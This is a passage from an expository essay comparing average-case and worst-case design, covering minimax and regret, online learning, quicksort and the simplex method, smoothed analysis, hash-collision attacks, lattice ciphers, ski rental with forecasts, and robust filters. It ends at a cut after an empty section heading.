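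Minimax and the statistical criterion are closely related. Wald showed that under fairly general conditions a minimax rule is a Bayes solution for a least favourable distribution, which is the distribution over the possible $F$ that makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible. He also showed that, under similar conditions, for any rule that is neither a Bayes solution nor a limit of Bayes solutions, there is another that never has a higher risk and sometimes has a lower one. A designer who distrusts averages will therefore often still choose the design with the best average performance for some distribution, so it is worth finding out what that distribution is and whether it is plausible.

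Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, works through an example that suits the gunner. Out of $n$ flights, $X$ turned left, and the gunner wants to estimate the long-run share $\theta$ of left turns with a small mean square error. The obvious estimate is $X/n$, whose risk is $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. This is largest when $\theta$ is one half. The minimax estimate is

$$\frac{X + \sqrt{n}/2}{n + \sqrt{n}}$$

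which is what the gunner would get by adding $\sqrt{n}$ imaginary flights, half of them to the left. Its risk is the same for every $\theta$:

$$\frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

Hoff finds this estimate by looking for a Bayes solution with constant risk. Any such solution is minimax, because a rule with a smaller maximum risk would also have a smaller average risk under the same probabilities, which is impossible when the Bayes solution minimizes that average.

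For 100 flights, the typical errors (the square roots of the risks), in percentage points, are as follows:

| True share of left turns | Obvious estimate | Minimax estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The minimax estimate reduces the worst-case error by half a point, but its errors are much larger when pilots nearly always turn the same way. It is better only if the true share is between about 29% and 71%. Hoff notes that this range shrinks as the sample grows, and with 10,000 flights it is only about 43% to 57%.

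The least favourable distribution shows why the trade is poor. The one Hoff derives for 100 flights puts about two thirds of its probability on shares between 35% and 65%, while the one for 10,000 flights is concentrated much closer to one half. A sensible belief about pilots would not depend on how many flights somebody planned to record.

The standard complaint against minimax is that it is too pessimistic. The American statistician Leonard Savage made the complaint precise in his 1951 review of Wald's book. Suppose that a factory is choosing between two controllers, and that its losses, in thousands of dollars, depend on whether the power fails:

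| | Power fails | Power holds |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 100 | 0 |
| Controller B | 99 | 90 |

Minimax prefers B because its maximum loss is smaller, although B reduces the loss by only 1 if the power fails and increases it by 90 if the power holds. Even a forecast of power failures that is right 99.9% of the time does not change this choice. If the factory used B only when the forecast predicted a failure, its expected loss in a failure would be 99.001, which is more than the 99 it would lose by always using B. Savage objected that a rule that can make evidence useless in this way is no good for statistics.

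Savage's remedy was to keep minimax but subtract from each loss the smallest loss possible in the same circumstances. The difference is now known as regret. A has a regret of 1 if the power fails and 0 if it holds, while B has a regret of 0 or 90, so A is now the better choice. Following the forecast is better still, with an expected regret of at most 0.09. Much of the pessimism therefore came from counting losses that no design could have avoided. Savage also defended minimax for groups whose members disagree about the probabilities, as a compromise that does not go strongly against anyone's opinion.

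Wiener's objection to treating nature as an enemy was different. He thought it wasted effort. He called it unjustified for a scientist to always play safe so that even a deceitful nature could not spoil the work. "We can not go through our communicative or scientific lives shadow-boxing with ghosts," he wrote. Physicists had found no reason to think that nature resists interpretation on purpose.

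This is a good argument against expecting nature to react, but Wald's main reason for using minimax was that the distribution may be unknown, not that nature might be hostile. Even if nature doesn't react, the gunner may face a distribution that nobody has measured. Wiener's argument is strongest where there is a long record from stable conditions. He gives no reason to trust an average when the record is short or missing, although the drawbacks of extra caution still matter.

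### Nelson and the record

Most human opponents can react, but Wiener (1960) didn't think a machine should assume they play perfectly either. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* gives two reasons. In a game as complicated as checkers, nobody can choose each move by working out the opponent's best reply, the best answer to that reply, and so on to the end of the game. Even if someone could, playing this way would not necessarily be the best policy against an opponent as limited as the player.

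Computer scientists have since solved checkers, which is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so the first reason no longer applies to that game. The second still applies, because minimax ranks all moves that preserve the draw as equal, though some may be far harder for a human opponent to answer than others.

Wiener's favourite example was Admiral Nelson, who fought the fleets of continental Europe with a British navy that had much more experience at sea. Nelson judged his enemies' skill by their record in earlier battles and took risks that would have been foolish against an equal. In the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener concedes that a cautious Nelson might also have won in the long run, but not decisively enough to set up the blockade that he credited with Napoleon's eventual downfall. Napoleon had himself beaten the Austrians in Italy by counting on their old-fashioned ideas of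 war. Wiener argued that both commanders succeeded by treating their opponents' past actions statistically, which applies his statistical criterion to an enemy.

Wiener's examples are weaker than they look, because he chose commanders who had won. Commanders who misread an opponent's record and lost would be evidence against his view. Nelson also relied on a weakness that his enemies could not quickly fix. A fleet needs years to gain experience, whereas a pilot who always turns left can turn right on the next flight. A record of opponents' abilities is therefore a safer basis for design than a record of their preferences.

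Wiener did see that opponents change. He wrote in the 1960 article that a chess player has to judge how much of the past is still relevant, and that an astute one may return to an older style because opponents are about to abandon the current one. Each such judgement requires a longer record than the last. He compared these levels of judgement to Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of classes, classes of classes, and so on, and thought that searching for the best policy at every level at once would lead only to confusion.

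Wiener's design for a chess machine, in the first edition of *Cybernetics*, applied von Neumann's method to only the next two or three moves. The machine would assume the opponent's best replies and score each line of play by conventional values for events such as checkmate, check and the loss or capture of pieces. He expected it to beat a careless player and lose to a good one. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he also observes that if a machine's values never change, an opponent who finds its weak point can use the same trick against it every time.

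Wiener favoured learning as the remedy. Between games, the machine would review its record to find which values would have favoured the moves that led to wins. It might, for instance, change the relative weights of command of the board, mobility and number of pieces from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel had written a checkers program that learned from experience, and after a day or so of practice it beat him fairly consistently. After more instruction and practice, Samuel learned to beat it again.

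A machine that learns can still be predictable, and an opponent who exploits this can make it do worse than a machine that learns nothing. Suppose the gunner always aims at the side the pilot has turned to more often so far, and aims left when the two are tied. A pilot who knows this rule can turn the other way every time. After 10,000 shells the gunner has hit nothing, but the pilot has turned left and right 5,000 times each, so a gunner who always aimed left would have hit the same sequence of turns 5,000 times.

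### A guarantee for any sequence of turns

The gunner can use the record and be less predictable by choosing at random, with probabilities based on the record. In 1957 the American statistician James Hannan proved that a player of a repeated game can do almost as well as the best fixed choice, whatever the opponent does. Such methods are now part of online learning, the study of machines that must act while they learn. Researchers again measure performance by regret, which here means the machine's total loss minus the total loss of the single option that would have done best over the same rounds.

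One simple method gives each of $N$ options a weight, starting at 1. In each round the machine picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then receives the loss $\ell$, between 0 and 1, that each option would have produced, and multiplies that option's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$. The number $\eta$ sets how fast the machine learns. The gunner has two options, and a miss counts as a loss of 1.

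The proof follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at $N$. After $T$ rounds the best option has weight $e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}}$, where $L_{\text{best}}$ is its total loss, and the sum cannot be smaller than that one weight. In each round, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that the sum shrinks at least by a factor of $e^{-\eta\bar{\ell} + \eta^2/8}$, where $\bar{\ell}$ is the machine's expected loss in that round. Putting the two facts together gives

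$$e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}} \le N\,e^{-\eta L_{\text{machine}} + \eta^2 T/8}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$L_{\text{machine}} - L_{\text{best}} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The first term is large if the machine learns too slowly, and the second if it reacts too strongly to each round. The best balance is $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, for which

$$L_{\text{machine}} - L_{\text{best}} \le \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

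With two options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59 losses, or 0.6% of the rounds. The learning rate is then about 0.024, so each miss lowers an option's weight by roughly 2.3%. The proof holds for any sequence of turns the pilot makes, whether or not they follow a distribution, as long as the pilot can't foresee the gunner's next random draw.

The gunner's expected hits from 10,000 shells are as follows:

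| Pilot's turns | Always aim left | Even mixture | Learning by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 70% of the time | 7,000 | 5,000 | at least 6,941 |
| Right every time | 0 | 5,000 | at least 9,941 |
| The worst sequence for each method | 0 | 5,000 | at least 4,941 |

By giving up at most 59 hits, the gunner gets nearly everything that Nelson's approach offers when the record holds, and nearly everything that von Neumann's offers when it does not. Most of that loss is unavoidable. If the pilot decides each turn by tossing a coin, every method expects 5,000 hits, while the side that comes up more often does so about 5,040 times on average. No method can therefore guarantee a regret much below 40.

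A small regret guarantees only that the machine does nearly as well as the best fixed option. If a pilot turns left for 5,000 rounds and right for the next 5,000, either fixed aim hits only 5,000 times, although a gunner who noticed the change could have hit nearly every time. The designer can add cleverer options, such as "aim wherever the pilot went last time", and the bound on regret rises only slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of options. With 1,000 options, it is about 186 losses. But a person still has to think of a good rule for the situation and include it among the options.

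The bound also requires that the loss in any single round be at most 1. If a machine can lose 1,000 in one round, the bound becomes 59,000. A loss that ends the game leaves no later rounds in which to learn. Wiener recognised this when he wrote that machines for nuclear war could not learn from real wars.

Regret has a further limitation when the pilot reacts to the guns. It compares the gunner's hits with those a fixed aim would have scored against the turns the pilot actually made, but a different aim would have changed those turns. Suppose the pilot always turns to the side where the gunner last aimed. A gunner who always aimed left would hit with every shell after the first. A gunner who learns by weights starts by aiming at each side about equally often, so the pilot also turns each way about equally often, and for a long time neither side looks much better than the other. The gunner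 can have almost no regret over those rounds and still miss with about half the shells.

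## Are algorithms better judged by their average or their worst running time?

A program that always sorts lists correctly makes no errors, but it can still take too long. The loss $L(x)$ for such a program is its running time, the number of steps it takes on input $x$. The average running time is the expected loss over an input distribution, and the worst-case running time is the largest number of steps on any input of a given size. Computer scientists mostly use the worst case. Pira and Rebentrost (2026) explain in *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* that, by this convention, a problem counts as hard if some of its instances are hard, even if most are easy.

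An algorithm's average and worst running times can differ greatly. Quicksort, which the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published in the early 1960s, takes one item from the list as the pivot and compares every other item with it. It puts the smaller items before the pivot and the larger ones after it, then sorts each part the same way.

Suppose that the list has 1,000 items and that the pivot is always the first one. If the list is already sorted, the first item is the smallest, so 999 comparisons put only that one item in its place. The next round needs 998 comparisons, and so on:

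$$999 + 998 + \dots + 1 = 499{,}500$$

If the list is in random order, the average is only about 10,986. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, sketches the usual proof. Take the $i$th and $j$th smallest items. They stay in the same part until some item from the $i$th to the $j$th becomes the pivot. If that pivot is one of the two, the algorithm compares them. If not, they go into different parts and never meet. There are $j-i+1$ candidates, all equally likely, so the chance of a comparison is $2/(j-i+1)$. The average total for $n$ items is the sum over all pairs:

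$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n}\frac{2}{j-i+1}$$

Neighbours in the final order always meet, while the smallest and largest of 1,000 items meet only 0.2% of the time.

The average running time depends on the assumption that every order is equally likely. A sorted list of 1,000 records would then almost never occur, since it is one of 1,000! possible orders, and 1,000! has 2,568 digits. In practice sorted lists are common, because people often sort a list again after adding few or no records.

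### Random pivots

The remedy is to pick each pivot at random. The proof then works for any list, because the pivot is equally likely to be any item in its part, whatever order the items arrived in. If $r$ stands for the machine's random choices, the expected number of comparisons satisfies

$$E_r[L(x,r)] \approx 10{,}986 \quad \text{for every list } x \text{ of 1,000 different items}$$

The average is now over the machine's own random choices instead of the inputs, so nobody has to know the input distribution. Unlucky choices can still slow the machine down, but it would need 499,500 comparisons only if it picked the smallest or largest remaining item every time, and the chance of that is less than one in $10^{2266}$.

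A designer who wants to avoid even that chance can use merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones and never needs more than 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 items. That is fewer than quicksort needs on average, but the number of comparisons is only a rough measure of running time. Programmers still often prefer quicksort because it needs little extra memory and usually runs fast on real computers.

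How much can random choices achieve? In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao applied von Neumann's minimax theorem to a game in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks the input. Yao's principle states that, with finitely many algorithms and inputs,

$$\min_{A}\max_{x} E[L(A,x)] = \max_{P}\min_{a} E_{x\sim P}[L(a,x)]$$

The left side is the expected time of the best randomised algorithm $A$ on its worst input. The right side is the average time of the best deterministic algorithm $a$, one that makes no random choices, on inputs from the distribution $P$ that is hardest for such algorithms. So to show that no randomised algorithm can guarantee less than a certain expected time, it is enough to find one distribution on which every deterministic algorithm takes at least that long on average.

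A list of 1,000 distinct items can be in any of 1,000! orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so if all orders are equally likely, sorting the list takes at least $\log_2(1000!)$ comparisons on average, or about 8,529. Therefore no method that sorts by comparing pairs, even a randomized one, can have a lower expected number on every such list. Quicksort with random pivots is within 29% of this limit.

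### The simplex method

Sorting has algorithms that are good by both measures. Linear programming was much harder to understand. The goal in a linear program is to find the largest value of a weighted sum, such as a refinery's profit, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as the oil and labour used. The plans within these limits form a region with flat sides, and if there is a best plan, there is one at a corner. The simplex method, which the American mathematician George Dantzig devised in the 1940s, moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the result until no neighbour is better. When several neighbours are better, the method uses a pivot rule to choose among them.

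*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that the number of moves the simplex method makes in practice grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of slightly squashed cubes on which Dantzig's rule visits every corner. A cube in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, so a problem with 50 variables would take about $10^{15}$ moves, or about 36 years at a million moves a second.

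A two-variable version is easy to follow. Maximise $x_2$ subject to

$$0 \le x_1 \le 1, \qquad \tfrac{1}{4}x_1 \le x_2 \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}x_1$$

The corners are $(0,0)$, $(1,\tfrac14)$, $(1,\tfrac34)$ and $(0,1)$. Starting from $(0,0)$, a rule that always changes the lowest-numbered variable that helps raises $x_1$ first and visits all four corners, with $x_2$ rising from 0 to ¼, ¾ and 1. But $(0,1)$ is next to the starting corner, so a rule that chose the largest improvement would reach it in one move. Each extra variable doubles the long route, while the short one remains a single move. Hosseini (2026), in *U-Examples*, concludes from such cases that the cube is an easy problem on which one rule goes the wrong way.

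Changing the pivot rule has not removed the difficulty. For almost every rule they analysed, including the one that takes the largest improvement, researchers found examples that require exponentially many moves. Hosseini lists as an open question whether any rule is always polynomial, meaning that its number of moves never exceeds some fixed power of the problem's size. *Polynomial sequences of Simplex pivots on 0/1-polytopes* (2026) proves a polynomial bound for the special case of regions whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates, by showing how to turn a short route between corners into a short sequence of simplex moves.

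Around 1979, the ellipsoid method became the first method with a polynomial worst-case running time for all linear programs. It was better than the simplex method by the worst-case standard but much slower in practice. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) explains that the method's worst case turned out to be typical. Interior-point methods followed a few years later. They are also polynomial in the worst case, and they compete with the simplex method in practice.

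Karl-Heinz Borgwardt tried to explain the simplex method's speed by averaging. From the late 1970s he analysed linear programs whose limits point in random directions, with all directions equally likely. With $d$ variables and $n$ limits drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the average number of corners on the path grows only as $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\log n}$. This result doesn't explain the method's speed on real linear programs because, as Bach and Huiberts point out, they have recognisable structure that Borgwardt's random ones lack.

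### The worst input, slightly disturbed

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two standards. An opponent chooses the worst input, and chance then disturbs it slightly. If $g$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size, the smoothed running time is

$$T(\sigma) = \max_{x}\; E_g\big[L(x + \sigma g)\big]$$

For a linear program, $x$ is the table of numbers that describes the constraints, scaled so that no row is longer than 1, and $g$ adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry. $T(\sigma)$ approaches the worst case as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, and Borgwardt's average when $\sigma$ is large enough for the noise to swamp the original numbers. The measure has the same form as Wald's minimax risk, since it is an average under the worst distribution in a stated family.

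If an algorithm has a low smoothed running time, almost any small change to a slow input produces a fast one, so a user is unlikely to encounter a slow input by accident.

Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed running time. Their bound, as Bach and Huiberts work it out, was of the order of

$$\sigma^{-30}\,d^{55}\,n^{86}$$

This is polynomial but useless as a forecast, because $d^{55}$ alone is $10^{110}$ for 100 variables. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang had reduced the power of the noise to $-3/2$ by 2023. Bach and Huiberts then proved an upper bound of

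$$O\!\left(\sigma^{-1/2}\,d^{11/4}\,(\log n)^{7/4}\right)$$

where $O$ means "at most a constant times". Making the noise 100 times smaller multiplies this bound by 10, whereas it multiplied the original one by $10^{60}$. They also constructed programs, with an enormous number of limits, in which some corners are so far apart that any simplex method needs at least of the order of

$$\sigma^{-1/2}\,d^{1/2}\,\big(\ln(4/\sigma)\big)^{-1/4}$$

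moves. The power $-1/2$ is therefore the best possible for the noise, apart from logarithms, though a gap remains in the power of $d$.

Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, question whether the theory explains how real software behaves. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, but Gaussian noise makes every entry non-zero. If the noise changes only the entries that were already non-zero, the Klee–Minty cubes can still take exponentially long to solve. The theory also gives better bounds for noisier data, while software manuals tell users to enter their data as precisely as they can. In one standard test problem, random changes of 0.1% to the entries of a single constraint made the original solution violate it by 150% on average. Those entries evidently depend on each other, though they look arbitrary, and independent noise destroys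 that dependence.

Bach and colleagues instead began by reading the code or manuals of four leading solvers and interviewing developers. Solvers accept small violations of the limits, typically about one part in a million, and deliberately add random changes of about that size to run faster. The researchers proved that a simplex method that does the same has a polynomial expected running time, provided the program is sensibly scaled. The bound grows roughly as $d^{3/2}$, and some of the other quantities in it can be measured on standard collections of test problems. As with random pivots, the machine supplies the randomness, so the result does not depend on noise in the user's data. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic and a pivot rule that the researchers chose because they could analyse it.

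### Who chooses the inputs?

Calculating an average running time requires a probability distribution over inputs, and people often don't agree on one for a general-purpose program. A sorting routine in a programming language may handle bank records in one office and DNA sequences in another. Roughgarden also warns of overfitting, where a designer tailors an algorithm so closely to an assumed distribution that it does badly if the assumption is slightly off.

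One defence is to rely on less information about the distribution. Suppose prizes of random value appear one at a time, and a player must either take the current prize and stop or lose it for good. The best strategy uses a separate threshold for every stage, calculated from all the later distributions. A much simpler strategy uses a single threshold, set so that there is an even chance that at least one prize reaches it. On average, this strategy wins at least half as much as a player who could foresee every prize, whatever order the distributions come in.

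The problem is harder when somebody wants the program to be slow. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) describes attacks on hash tables, which programs use to store and find items quickly. A formula called a hash function turns each item into a slot number. Usually the items spread out and each search is short. If they all land in one slot, the program has to search one long list. This is so unlikely with randomly chosen items that programmers had mostly ignored it.

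The formula was public, so Crosby and Wallach could calculate items that collide. In about an hour of computing, they generated roughly 90,000 text strings for each of two versions of the programming language Perl. One version took 6,506 seconds to store the strings designed against it, but under 2 seconds to store those designed against the other version. Both sets had the same number of strings, of the same length, so the collisions explain the difference. Crosby and Wallach also sent chosen packets to a network security monitor called Bro. They made it drop 71% of its traffic, though sending the packets took less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides.

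Their remedy was universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a large family and keeps the choice secret. Any two different items then have a small chance of colliding. With 90,000 items in 131,072 slots and a collision chance of one in 131,072, the expected number of colliding pairs is about 31,000, compared with about 4 billion when all the items share a slot. This holds for any items the attacker chooses without knowing the function. A server for internet addresses already had a cruder defence, which was to stop searching a slot after 100 items and treat the address as missing. This limits the running time but sometimes discards a useful answer.

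Slow inputs remain a practical problem. In *ShadowProbe*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined automated code analysis with a language model that writes candidate slow inputs, then timed the programs on larger and larger examples. They found 162 previously unknown weaknesses in five large software projects, and maintainers have confirmed 84. One was in a Python function that fills in the variables in a file path. The function searches and copies the text again for every variable, so an input with twice as many variables takes about four times as long.

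Such attacks are a good reason to want a worst-case guarantee, or at least secret randomness, but a poor reason to judge every program by its slowest input. In *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, also from 2020, Roughgarden argues that outside security it is "rather paranoid and incoherent" to suppose that an opponent picks the data after seeing the algorithm. Wiener similarly complained about scientists shadow-boxing with ghosts.

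Roughgarden's cache example shows how worst-case analysis can fail to separate better algorithms from worse ones. A computer keeps a few pages of data in a fast memory, the cache, and must fetch the others from slow memory. When the cache is full, the computer needs a policy for which page to remove. If there is one more page than the cache can hold, an opponent can always request the missing one, so every policy without random choices has to fetch from slow memory on every request. These policies are therefore equal in the worst case, just as Wiener's predictors were when judged by their largest possible error. Yet removing the page that has gone unused for longest usually works better than removing the one that arrived first, because programs tend to return to pages they used recently.

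Susanne Albers and colleagues recovered the difference in 2005 by restricting the inputs. Suppose that any $n$ requests in a row involve at most $\sqrt{n}$ different pages, rounded up. For a cache of $m$ pages, the general formula that Roughgarden gives then simplifies to a failure rate of at most

$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

over a long run, if the machine removes the page unused for longest. With 100 pages that is about 1%. Removing the oldest arrival does not always achieve the best rate under restrictions of this kind. The result is still a worst-case guarantee and needs no probabilities, but someone has to check that real requests fit the restriction.

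A good worst case is a great advantage in a general-purpose routine because users don't need to know anything about their inputs. When the guarantee adds little running time, as in sorting, there is little reason to do without it. But when the only algorithm with a good worst case is slow on every input, insisting on the guarantee can mean rejecting a method that is usually fast, such as the simplex method.

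### Problems that have to be hard on average

A cipher's security depends on the attacker's algorithms being slow, but slowness only in the worst case gives little protection. Suppose no fast algorithm can break every key of a cipher, but one can break 99% of them. Breaking the cipher is hard by the usual worst-case convention, yet the cipher is useless. For the same reason, a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself make any cipher safe, because it would only show that every fast algorithm fails on some instances of certain problems.

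A cipher needs a problem that is hard on average, so that any fast attack has a negligible chance of breaking a randomly drawn key. The usual objection to averages does not apply here, because the designer chooses the distribution of keys and the user's software draws from it.

For some problems, the hardest instances are no harder than the average one. Many ciphers rely on the difficulty of finding $x$ from the value of $g^x$ modulo a large prime. Suppose that a program can do this for 1% of values. To find an $x$ that the program misses, an attacker picks a random number $s$ and multiplies $g^x$ by $g^s$, which gives $g^{x+s}$. The result is equally likely to be any of the possible values, so each attempt has a 1% chance of success. After about 100 attempts, the program finds $x+s$, and the attacker subtracts $s$ to get $x$. Like quicksort's random pivots, this method turns any input into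 a random one. But it works only within a single choice of $g$ and the prime, and other choices may be easier.

In 1996 the computer scientist Miklós Ajtai proved something stronger, linking the average case of one problem to the worst case of another. The worst-case problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, often so skewed that it is hard to find a short step from one grid point to another. The average-case problem starts with a random table $A$ of whole numbers and asks for a list $z$ of small whole numbers, not all zero, such that

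$$Az \equiv 0 \pmod q$$

which means that every entry of $Az$ is a multiple of $q$. Ajtai showed that a fast program for random tables, even one that succeeded only occasionally, would give a fast way to find fairly short steps in every lattice.

In a simplified modern version, the reduction starts with any lattice and some long steps in it. It generates random displacements large enough that each one ends at a nearly uniform position within a grid cell. Rounding these positions gives the columns of a random table. The program then finds small numbers $z$ that make the rounded positions cancel. Combining the displacements using the same numbers, and correcting for the rounding, gives a lattice step. This step is short because its length comes only from the displacements and the rounding errors. Repeating the process with the new steps shortens them further, down to a limit.

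The theorem implies that if no fast algorithm can find such steps in every lattice, then none can solve more than a negligible share of the random tables. Nobody has proved that condition. The steps found may also be longer than the shortest by a factor that grows with the dimension, and steps of that length may be easier to find. Designers of lattice ciphers therefore set key sizes mainly by how much computation the best known attacks need. The theorem still rules out one serious worry, that the designer picked an easy distribution of keys from an otherwise hard problem.

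### Using a forecast without trusting it

Some algorithms must act before they have seen the whole input. The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for $b$, without knowing how many days the trip will last. A skier who knew the length of the trip would pay the smaller of $b$ and the number of days. Computer scientists judge a rule for when to buy by its competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio of its cost to this optimum.

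Without a forecast, the skier should rent for $b-1$ days and buy on day $b$. The cost is then never more than twice the optimum, and no rule without random choices can guarantee a lower ratio for every price. With a forecast, the skier could follow it and keep renting as long as it predicts a short trip. This is optimal when the forecast is right, but if the trip runs much longer than predicted, the cost could reach any multiple of the optimum.

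Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) propose a compromise in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, first presented in 2018. The buyer chooses a number $k$ between 0 and 1, then buys on day $kb$ if the forecast is for at least $b$ days and on day $b/k$ if it is for fewer, rounding up in both cases. The cost is at most $1+k$ times the optimum if the forecast is right and at most $1+1/k$ times if it is wrong.

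Suppose skis cost 100 to buy and $k = 0.5$. If the forecast is for a long trip, the skier rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, for a total of 149. The optimum for a long trip is 100, so the ratio of cost to optimum is just under 1.5. If the trip instead ends on day 50, the optimum is 50 and the ratio is just under 3. If the forecast is for a short trip, the skier rents until day 200 and buys then if the trip is still going. This is optimal if the trip is short, but a trip of 200 days or more costs 299, just under three times the optimum. The ratio stays below 1.5 as long as the forecast falls on the correct side of 100 days.

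Whether a forecast is worth using depends on how reliable it is. If it is right with probability $p$, the expected ratio is at most $p(1+k) + (1-p)(1+1/k)$. This is below 2, the guarantee without a forecast, when $p$ is greater than $1/(1+k)$.

| $k$ | Ratio if the forecast is right | Ratio if it is wrong | Reliability needed to beat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 67% |
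| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 91% |

These percentages compare guarantees, so a less reliable forecast may still save money on actual trips.

Wei and Zhang proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) that this trade-off is the best possible. A rule without random choices that guarantees $1+k$ for every correct forecast cannot guarantee less than $1+1/k$ for every wrong one. But the proof concerns the worst forecast, and Li, Christianson and Li show in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) that a rule tailored to each forecast can sometimes do better. For example, if the forecast is for a short trip, the skier can buy on day 100 instead of day 200. The cost is still optimal if the forecast is right, and is now at most twice the optimum if it is wrong. However, a tiny error in the forecast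 can be expensive. If the forecast is for 99 days and the trip lasts 100, buying on the last day brings the total to 199, whereas renting throughout would have cost 100.

A forecast can also give a probability for each possible trip length, as Wiener's criterion requires. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) compares the skier's average cost with that of the best policy for the true probabilities. A skier who wants to stay within order $\sqrt{b}$ of that policy's cost when the forecast is correct must risk an extra cost of order $b\log b$ when it is badly wrong.

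## What happens when the real inputs differ from the expected ones?

A skier's forecast can be wrong, and so can the input distribution that a designer assumes. Take the filter with a gain of 0.8, the best choice for a signal of power 4 in noise of power 1. For a gain of $a$ and a noise power of $N$, its mean square error is

$$4(1-a)^2 + a^2N$$

If the actual noise has power 9, so that it is typically three times as large as the designer expected, the filter with a gain of 0.8 has an error of 5.92. The best gain for that much noise is 4/13, or about 0.31, which gives an error of 2.77. Even a filter that ignored its readings and always output zero would do better than the designer's filter, with an error of 4.

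A designer who knows only that the noise power lies between 1 and 9 could use the gain of 4/13 from the start. More noise means a larger error whatever the gain, so the worst case is a noise power of 9. The gain of 4/13 gives the smallest error in that case, which makes it the minimax choice. Its error never exceeds 2.77 within the range, but at a noise power of 1 it is 2.01, compared with 0.80 for the best gain at that noise power.

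| Noise power | Gain 0.8 | Gain 0.5 | Gain 4/13 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 1.75 | 2.20 | 1.71 |
| 9 | 5.92 | 3.25 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

Compared with the gain of 0.8, the lower gain of 4/13 increases the error by 1.21 when the noise power is 1 and reduces it by 3.15 when the noise power is 9. If the noise power is always one of these two values, the lower gain has the smaller expected error when the chance of 9 is above 28%. The expected error depends on the noise only through its average power, so a designer who knows that chance can calculate a gain that does better than either. With a 10% chance of 9, the average noise power is 1.8 and the best gain is 0.69. Its expected error is 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the gain of 0.8 and 2.09 for the gain of 4/13.

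A design can also give partial protection against unexpected inputs. To make minimax less pessimistic, Savage subtracted the loss that no design could have avoided. A gain of 0.5 is almost exactly the best choice by that measure, because its error is never more than 0.48 above the lowest possible error anywhere in the range. The error can be as much as 1.21 above the lowest possible with a gain of 4/13, and 3.15 above it with a gain of 0.8.

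### Robust filters

A designer may know a signal's total power well but not its spectrum, which is how that power is divided among frequencies. *Robust Techniques for Signal Processing* (Kassam and Poor, 1984) surveys filters designed for this situation. In one example, the designer assumes smooth formulas for the spectra of the signal and the noise, but reliably knows only their total powers and the share of each that lies below a certain frequency, which is half for the signal and about 6% for the noise.

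When the signal and the noise have equal power, their formulas give these mean square errors, as shares of the signal's power:

| Filter | Error if the assumed spectra are right | Largest error for any spectra that fit the known shares |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener filter for the assumed spectra | 29% | 113% |
| Robust filter | 38% | 38% |
| Always output zero | 100% | 100% |

The Wiener filter can again be worse than useless, and Kassam and Poor found the same at every noise level they plotted. The robust filter multiplies everything below the boundary frequency by 0.89 and everything above it by 0.35. Because the gain is constant on each side, the error is the same for all spectra that fit the known shares of power. That error is nine percentage points higher than the Wiener filter's when the inputs are as expected.

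The general method resembles Wald's. Poor showed in *On Robust Wiener Filtering* (1980) that the designer can find the least favourable pair of spectra, the signal and noise that are hardest to separate, and then build the ordinary Wiener filter for that pair. This works if any mixture of two permitted spectra is also permitted. *Robust Wiener-Kolmogorov Theory* extends the method to predictors, which can use only past readings.

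In another common case, the designer trusts a spectrum except for a small fraction of its power, which could be at any frequency. The robust filter then follows the Wiener filter but keeps its gain between an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit guards against unexpected noise at frequencies where the signal should dominate, and the lower limit stops the filter from discarding a signal where only noise was expected.

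Engineers had earlier found a way to assume less about the distribution without considering a worst case. Wiener's theory required the designer to know the statistics of everything random in the signal and the exact form of everything else. In 1950 Zadeh and Ragazzini, in *An Extension of Wiener's Theory of Prediction*, let the signal include a polynomial in time of which the designer knew only the degree, such as a steady course of unknown position and speed. They required the prediction to be right on average for every such polynomial, then minimised the mean square error from the random part. The memory-point rule that competed with Wiener's predictor already predicted any straight flight at constant speed exactly, so it needed no statistics of speeds.

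Kassam and Poor recommend adaptive filters, which measure the conditions and adjust themselves, when the range of possible conditions is so wide that the performance a worst-case design can guarantee would be unacceptable. But an adaptive filter needs time and data to estimate the conditions, and its estimates are still imperfect.

### Controllers with no guaranteed margin

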